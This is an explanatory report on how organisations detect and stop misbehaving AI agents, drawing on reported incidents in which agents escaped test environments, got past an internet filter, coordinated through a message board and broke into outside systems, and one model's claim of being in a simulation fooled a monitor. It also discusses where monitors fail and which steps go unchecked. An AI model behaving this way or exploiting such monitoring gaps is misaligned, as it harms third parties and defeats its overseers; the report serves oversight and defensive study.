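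- The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes.
- The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and whoever answers may end the run.
- If staff can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- If nobody answers within "a short period of time", software will end the evaluation. OpenAI is still building this part.

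The important change is that the new rule would require staff to have a reason to let a run continue. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent can keep running for an hour after the monitor flags it. Detecting the problem and carrying out the pause take additional time. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. An hour would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, and these rules don't replace a technical block.

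The rule's effect depends heavily on which alerts staff may call "false". The alert of 27 June was true, since agents were scanning the network. A hurried responder could still close a similar alert as a false positive because scanning is normal in a hacking test. The rule would be harder to misuse if it required staff to check whether the agent had stayed within the systems it was allowed to touch. It also depends on someone first rating the alert as severe, and a network scan may not sound severe.

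### Would the monitor have paged in time?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its monitors at the time did not cover these evaluations.

The timing OpenAI claims is plausible. It requires the system to have flagged something before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents reached the internet 76 hours before the break-in and started the new message board 60 hours before it, and they often described what they were doing in their reasoning. A monitor that flagged only the later discovery of working Hugging Face credentials would have given 19 hours' notice, which is less than OpenAI claims but still plenty for a team that can pause agents within an hour.

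The evidence for the claim is weaker. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at finding these kinds of behaviour in past runs. It doesn't say whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If it does, OpenAI may have judged the system on the same incident it used to improve it. OpenAI also doesn't say how many harmless runs the system would have flagged that week, and in a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents the number could be large. Staff may not look carefully at a real page that arrives with 300 false ones.

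A fairer test would be to run the pre-investigation version of the monitor on all the evaluations from early July and count the pages it sends. OpenAI could then give those pages to on-call staff, without telling them which week the pages came from, and see which runs the staff paused.

Even a perfect result would show only that the new monitor would have paged someone. OpenAI's ordinary security tools had already alerted staff 14 days and 5 days before the break-in, far earlier than the monitor would have. The extra alert would have helped if it had described agents cooperating to escape their test, which is much harder to dismiss than a network scan, but it would have made little difference if the person reading it had given the same advice as on 27 June.

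### The incident of 20 September

An early test of the new rules came on Sunday 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools, until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

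The Associated Press linked the pause to other incidents, from the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026), so it is unclear how much of the pause the September incident explains. Even so, OpenAI had become much more willing to stop. In July it restarted evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory, but in September it extended the pause well beyond the run that had gone wrong.

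The dates don't show whether it had also become faster. Judging that would require knowing when the agent got past the filter on the 20th, when a person learned of it, and when the run stopped. If OpenAI published these three times for every severe alert, outsiders could check whether staff keep to the 30 minutes.

### Who may stop an agent

OpenAI says it will define who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It makes sense to give these powers to different people. Everyone on call should be able to order a pause without asking permission, because a mistaken one is usually easy to undo. Restarting by mistake can repeat the original failure, so the person who approves a restart should have read the run's whole history and should not be waiting for its results.

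Everyone who might naturally decide whether to stop an agent has a drawback. The agent's owner wants the work finished, as does a user who triages alerts about their own run. An analyst on call has less at stake but may not know what a stop would interrupt. A senior manager can weigh both sides but may not be available at the weekend. An organisation can involve all three by letting the analyst pause the agent, asking the owner to explain what it was doing, and leaving the restart to the manager.

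Analysts also need to know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. An analyst who has had to apologise for several such stops will hesitate over the next one, even if the written rule allows it. Managers can check for this hesitation by looking at how often analysts stop agents. If the desk has handled hundreds of severe alerts and never paused an agent, either its alerts are poor or its analysts don't feel free to act.

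Operators can stop an agent without switching everything off. An agent halfway through moving a customer database may do less harm if it finishes the current batch first. Revoking its access to outside addresses may be enough while someone investigates. Waymo's cars, which pull over somewhere safe when they lose their connection, are a good model because their designers decided in advance what would count as a safe stop.

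### When nobody answers

If nobody responds to a page, the agent will usually continue unless the organisation has decided that it should stop. A pause is worth ordering if the harm it causes is less than the alert's priority score, which is the chance that the alert is real multiplied by the damage a person could still prevent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gets 20 severe pages a month, two of which are real, and that staff miss two of the 20 on average. A failure that nobody stops costs $500,000, and pausing a run costs $5,000. The missed pages include 0.2 real failures a month on average, so letting agents continue after a missed page costs about $100,000 a month. Pausing a run for each missed page costs $10,000 a month. Agents should therefore stop by default when nobody answers a page, as long as a pause costs less than $50,000.

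For some agents, a pause does more harm than that. If a hospital's agent assigns patients to beds, stopping it at 3 a.m. could delay urgent care, so the default might be to switch to a simpler manual procedure. One faulty monitoring rule could also automatically stop every agent in a company overnight, and an attacker who learned what triggers the alerts could do the same on purpose. A limit on how many agents software may stop without a person involved would contain this, but it would also leave faulty agents running in a real mass failure such as the one in July. An evaluation doesn't need such a limit, because nobody outside the laboratory depends on the agents in it.

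Stopping also becomes more disruptive the longer it is delayed. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold, which it says came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Pausing a single evaluation on 27 June would have caused a tiny fraction of that disruption. But this comparison overstates the case for stopping early, because it counts only the one alert that mattered. A fair comparison would include the disruption from pausing for every alert that looked equally worrying at the time, and OpenAI hasn't published how many there were.

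### What held OpenAI back

People saw the message board in May and investigated on 27 June and again on 5 July, so a shortage of attention doesn't explain the early alerts well. OpenAI reports no alerts between the restart and 19 July, because its monitors of the agents' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. More analysts would have had no alerts to review during that period.

The on-call staff on 27 June thought it unnecessary to stop the run, and nobody is known to have wanted to stop it but lacked permission. This makes unclear authority a weaker explanation for why they didn't stop it, even though OpenAI's new rules clarify who may stop a run, which suggests that this was unclear before.

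The clearest evidence is that teams did not share what they knew. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. One team had seen the board almost six weeks earlier, and the responders of 27 June had identified it eight days earlier. Without that information, the outage looked like a security hole the company could patch, so restarting after the patch seemed reasonable.

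Limited staff attention may still have played a part. Connecting three reports from different teams takes time, and two of them arrived at weekends, one of them the Fourth of July weekend. OpenAI hasn't said how many people were on call or how much else they were handling.

Sharing what people already knew would have taken little effort. All three sightings concerned Artifactory, so a shared record of unexplained agent behaviour, organised by affected system, would have listed them together. The person approving the restart on 7 July could have been required to read the Artifactory entries first.

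## Measuring how long failures go unnoticed

OpenAI took nine days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Security teams often take longer to notice a human intruder, and they have been measuring this delay, which they call dwell time, for well over a decade. Their figures are the best available comparison for AI failures, although they can easily mislead.

### Dwell time in computer security

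The median dwell time in intrusions that Mandiant investigated fell from 146 days in 2015 (Fixed Intel) to 16 days in 2022 (Reed, 2023). It was 10 days in 2023 and 11 in 2024, then rose to 14 in 2025 (Mandiant, *M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers. The median for each group was 122 days.

The delay depends heavily on who notices:

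| How the victim found out | Median, 2024 | Median, 2025 | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or tools | 10 days | 9 days | 43% | 52% |
| An outsider told it | 26 days | 25 days | 43% | 34% |
| All cases | 11 days | 14 days | 100% | 100% |

The 2024 medians come from Google Cloud, and the 2025 split comes second-hand from an article that longform.social reposted. In the remaining 14% of cases each year, the attackers announced themselves. The median for those cases was 5 days in 2024.

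Intrusions that outsiders report last nearly three times as long as those the victim's own staff find. Outsiders mostly report intrusions that the staff have already missed, so the longer duration isn't evidence that outsiders are slow.

The table also shows that the overall median rose by three days in 2025, even though both groups got a day faster and more victims found the intrusion themselves. This is possible because a median depends only on the middle case. Mandiant found slightly fewer intrusions within a week and more after one week to six months, which raised the median. An organisation that tracks only the median of its own detection times could miss such a shift. It would do better to track the share of failures it notices before its deadline.

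### Why the median misleads

Mandiant can only measure intrusions that somebody found. An intrusion that began in 2025 and is still unnoticed isn't in the 2025 figures, so the true typical delay is longer by an unknown amount.

Better monitoring can make dwell time look worse, because dwell time is measured only for intrusions that are found. Suppose a company finds three intrusions, after 5, 10 and 15 days, for a median of 10. It then buys a better tool and finds two more, which had gone unnoticed for 200 and 400 days. The median rises to 15 days, even though the company now knows about more of its intrusions.

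Sometimes nobody can tell when an intrusion began because the logs from that time have been deleted. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back in, lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. Logs can also expire before anyone notices an intrusion by an agent. Anthropic took between six and eight months to find an intrusion by one of its models, so a company that kept its logs only for the EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would have had no record of it left to search.

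Ransomware, by contrast, lowers the median, because attackers have to reveal themselves to demand payment. In 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Suppose nine ordinary intrusions last 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 20, 30, 60 and 120 days, for a median of 14. Adding four ransomware cases of 3, 4, 5 and 5 days lowers the median to 10, even though detection has not improved.

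The security company Sophos reports separate figures for ransomware and other intrusions. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) gives Sophos's median detection times as 4 days for ransomware and 11.5 days for everything else, in cases where Sophos came in to respond to an incident. For customers Sophos was already monitoring, the medians were 3 days and 1 day. The difference is large for intrusions other than ransomware, but Sophos sells the monitoring, and customers who pay for it may be better protected in other ways.

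AI failures also vary in how easy they are to notice. An agent deleting a live database is as obvious as a ransom note, but an agent copying data using access it legitimately has is more like the North Korean IT workers, and people may need months to notice it.

### How long AI failures lasted

In the table, a failure counts as found once the organisation that ran the agent or was responsible for the model knew about it. A victim may have noticed something earlier without knowing where it came from.

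| Failure | Began | Found | Found by | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes PocketOS's database | 24 April 2026 | Within 10 minutes | The company's founder | Within 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July (9 days later) | OpenAI staff following up another alert | 21 July (1 day later) |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | April 2026, for the earliest | 24 July (12 to 16 weeks later) | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July (6 days later) |
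| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August (6 to 8 months later) | Anthropic staff collecting records for METR | 9 September (1 to 6 weeks later) |
| Contractors misuse a key to Anthropic's models | Several weeks before discovery | April 2026 | An outsider, who sent a tip | 14 August (about 4 months later) |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters are off for contractors | May 2025 | About April 2026 (11 months later) | Anthropic | 14 August (about 4 months later) |

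Two other cases have less complete dates. An OpenAI agent reportedly opened files on an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August, a delay of 44 to 74 days. Google's Gemini reportedly broke into outside systems during a test in May, but we can't calculate the delay without a discovery date.

The failure that damaged the agent owner's business was noticed within minutes, while those that affected outsiders took days or months. The pattern is tentative with so few cases, but it makes sense. PocketOS could see that its database was gone, whereas nothing at Anthropic stopped working when Claude entered another company's systems. Like Mandiant's series, the table omits failures that nobody has found or disclosed.

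The misuse of the key is the clearest example of slow detection followed by a fast response. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning of it. If the "several weeks" before detection were three, detection took more than 99% of the total time, and responding twice as fast would have barely shortened the incident.

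### How Anthropic found its incidents

The evidence of the Claude break-ins had been in Anthropic's records all along. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A similar weekly search would have found each incident within about a week, if Anthropic had known what to search for.

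The models had been attempting exercises that required breaking into a fictional company's computers. A misconfiguration left them connected to the real internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a monitor that lagged by several hours could have alerted someone before the run ended.

Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had detected the activity. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to the package index PyPI, which automatically removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it. Despite the removal, Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own later review.

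In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic found them itself, but only after another company's failure prompted it to look.

The first review also missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent's search to choose which records to review, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling records for METR's independent investigation, and one of them contained the January break-in.

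Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

Some accounts, including *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026), wrongly credit the wider scan with finding the January case. The error matters for planning a review because the first search failed by leaving out the relevant runs, and preparing the records for an outsider was enough to reveal the gap.

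The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the scan. The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, so it was unsuited to finding failures inside Anthropic's own systems, such as the agent's deletion of jobs on a computing cluster.

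### Discovery and disclosure

Goryachev also writes that Anthropic caught the January incident eight months later, but that is roughly when the public learned of it. Anthropic had known since August. Combining the delays in detection and disclosure makes it impossible to tell whether a company has poor monitoring or is slow to admit what it found.

A third delay is the time it takes to tell the victims. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations, or tried to, on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents and three days before the public announcement. Until they were told, the organisations had no reason to replace the passwords and keys that Claude had obtained.

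Laws that require companies to report incidents mostly affect disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that these duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. If a law had required notice within 15 days, the January case would have become public at most 24 days earlier, still more than six months after the break-in. Such a law could even discourage companies from searching their records, because a company that doesn't search has nothing to report. Requiring companies to search their records regularly would avoid this, though regulators would have to decide what counts as an adequate search.

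The filters on contractors' conversations were working again by about April, but the public didn't learn of the gap until August, when Anthropic published its regular Risk Report. With earlier disclosure, other developers could have spent those four months checking their own systems for the same fault.

### Filters that never ran

Both the setting that turned off the contractors' filters and the log of what the filters would have flagged were meant only for internal use. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the affected platforms and held around 133 million exchanges with the models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026.

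Mandiant recommends an alert that goes off when logs unexpectedly stop. That is a good defence against an intruder who switches off logging, but it would not have helped here, because the filters had never run on this traffic, so there was no drop to notice. Anthropic could have found the fault by comparing the number of exchanges on the platforms, which would have been in the millions, with the number the filters had checked, which was zero.

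After Anthropic learned of the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything people had written to the models during those months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

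That conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the worst conversations. If it missed a subtle one, the staff missed it too. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would be a partial check.

Anthropic had already published a risk assessment while the filters were off. It has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and says it now thinks similar problems are more likely to exist.

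### Planting failures

The most direct way to test monitoring is to plant a known failure and see whether it reaches a person who recognises it. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. An organisation with agents can do much the same:

1. Someone who knows the work takes a harmless trajectory and adds a failure to it, such as an email that sends client records to an outside address.
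2. The organisation inserts the trajectory where agents' logs first enter the monitoring system.
3. One person keeps a list of the planted trajectories, which nobody at the monitoring desk can see.
4. The system records when each stage passes the trajectory on or discards it.
5. When an analyst escalates it, the organisation reveals the test before anyone shuts down a real agent.

The result that matters is end-to-end sensitivity, the share of all failures that a person recognises:

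end-to-end sensitivity = share covered × share flagged × share kept by the filter × share recognised by the reviewer

Each stage can look good while the whole chain does badly. Here is what happens to 100 failures:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the record | 90% | 90 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 81 |
| The second filter keeps it | 90% | 73 |
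| The reviewer recognises it | 80% | 58 |

People catch 58% of the failures. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 65%, and perfect reviewers would raise it to 73%. For people to catch 90%, each of the four stages would have to pass on more than 97% of the failures that reach it.

Multiplying the rates is correct only if each one applies to the failures that reach its stage. A reviewer's score on obvious examples from a training course may not apply to the failures that get past two filters. An organisation can avoid the multiplication by sending planted failures through the whole chain and counting how many a person recognises at the end.

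A handful of planted failures is enough to reveal a broken filter, but not to measure sensitivity precisely. If people recognise 29 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 72%. If they recognise 116 of 200, the range narrows to 51% to 65%.

Planted failures also avoid the main problem with dwell time, because the organisation knows when each one began and how many nobody found. Suppose it plants ten and people find six, after 10, 15, 20, 30, 45 and 90 minutes. The median for those six is 25 minutes, which is the figure a series like Mandiant's would report. If the four that nobody found are counted as taking longer than the rest, the median for all ten is 67.5 minutes.

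Reviewers may learn to recognise planted failures, for instance because the invented client names look wrong, or start to assume that any dramatic alert is a test. Claude made a similar error when it treated real companies as part of an exercise. Reviewers should therefore have to respond to every alert as if it were real until someone tells them otherwise. Planted failures also let reviewers see failures more often, which should help them miss fewer real ones if the low-prevalence effect applies to text.

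### Replaying past failures

Past incidents make the most realistic plants. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents to see whether its monitoring would now catch them:

- New monitors that can block an action before it happens caught the behaviour reliably.
- The filters against hacking on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three.
- The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.
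- New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards caught the others but missed the incident involving Mythos 5, the one that worried Anthropic most.

In the incident that the last group missed, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. A human reviewer might also have believed this explanation. Organisations should therefore plant some failures in which the agent gives a convincing but false excuse.

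Replays probably overstate how well a monitor will do on new failures. Anthropic developed some of these monitors after the incidents, so they may work better on those cases. Three incidents are also too few for a reliable rate.

### Drills and random reading

Because a drill uses a real agent, it can reveal agents whose work is never logged, which inserting a false log can't do. In a drill, someone has an agent copy a file of invented client records to an outside address that the organisation secretly controls. The agent should run on an ordinary employee's setup at an inconvenient time, such as a Saturday evening. The organisation then records when the monitor flags the action, when a person opens the alert and when they stop the agent.

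Mandiant similarly recommends hiring friendly attackers and measuring how long the security team takes to detect and respond to them. Only one or two people should know when the drill will happen, because staff who know will be waiting for the alert. At least one of those people must be reachable throughout, to stop responders from shutting down important services or calling the police over an invented leak.

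Drills take too much effort to repeat hundreds of times, so they are a poor way to estimate sensitivity. They are better at finding specific faults that a single drill can reveal, such as a phone number that no longer works or an analyst who lacks permission to revoke access.

Both methods test only for failures that someone has imagined. Reading randomly chosen trajectories that no monitor flagged can reveal other kinds, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. If reviewers read *n* trajectories and find nothing, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Reading 1,000 trajectories at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, and even if reviewers find no failures, there could be as many as about 30,000 among 10 million trajectories.

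The same 250 hours are more useful when spent on a smaller, riskier group. If only 20,000 of the trajectories could have changed a payment, finding no failures in a sample of 1,000 of them would put the upper limit for that group at about 60 failures. Both limits assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read, and the experiments with coding and browsing agents suggest they won't.

Some of the sample should still come from the work that seems safest. thezvi criticises Anthropic for not monitoring steps in which the agent uses no tools, and argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review. Otherwise, a model that works out which steps nobody checks could do its planning in those steps. He also wants monitors to flag anything they can't make sense of, even if it breaks no rule. That would produce more false alerts, so a team might review these cases along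 with the random sample instead of alerting the person on call.

### What the laboratories publish

Outsiders can't yet calculate end-to-end sensitivity for any AI developer. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about monitors that read records of agents' actions afterwards. Both companies test these monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful.

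GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag these attacks but not how often the attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. It also criticises OpenAI for relying on incidents that employees reported, which may be only the obvious ones. GovAI knew of no other developer that had published anything about such monitoring.

It recommends that companies:

1. report what share of their models' outputs they monitor, for each type of use;
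2. report what share of synthetic attacks reach human review;
3. report what share of those attacks the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

The first three numbers multiply to give the end-to-end figure. In the example, a company would report 90% coverage, 81% of attacks reaching review and 80% of those escalated, which again comes to 58%. Outsiders would learn from the fourth number how long detection takes, including the steps done by people.

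Anthropic has since disclosed more about the second number in its August Risk Report, which, according to thezvi, shows that the second stage of filtering cuts false positives about 185-fold but also discards many true positives, in two cases most of them. If the filter in the example kept half of the real failures that reached it instead of 90%, people would catch 32% overall. Using the filter could still be reasonable, because without it reviewers would have to read about 185 times as many false alerts. But the report confirms GovAI's point that the share of attacks a monitor flags can be much higher than the share a person sees.

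Publishing such figures carries some risk, because a detailed list of what nobody monitors would help a dishonest employee or an agent trying to avoid detection. In its first recommendation, GovAI asks only for shares by type of use, which reveal less, and a company could give the rest to an outside auditor.

A bigger problem is that a company can improve its second and third numbers by writing easier attacks. The fifth recommendation is supposed to prevent this, but nobody has a collection of real sabotage attempts to compare the synthetic ones with. Companies could let outsiders write some of the attacks, and could publish examples that the monitors missed as well as ones they caught.

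GovAI designed its recommendations for deliberate sabotage by an AI system, which is a small part of what an ordinary organisation needs to catch. A bank that adopts them should also plant unintentional mistakes, such as an agent accepting a passport in one surname and an application in another.
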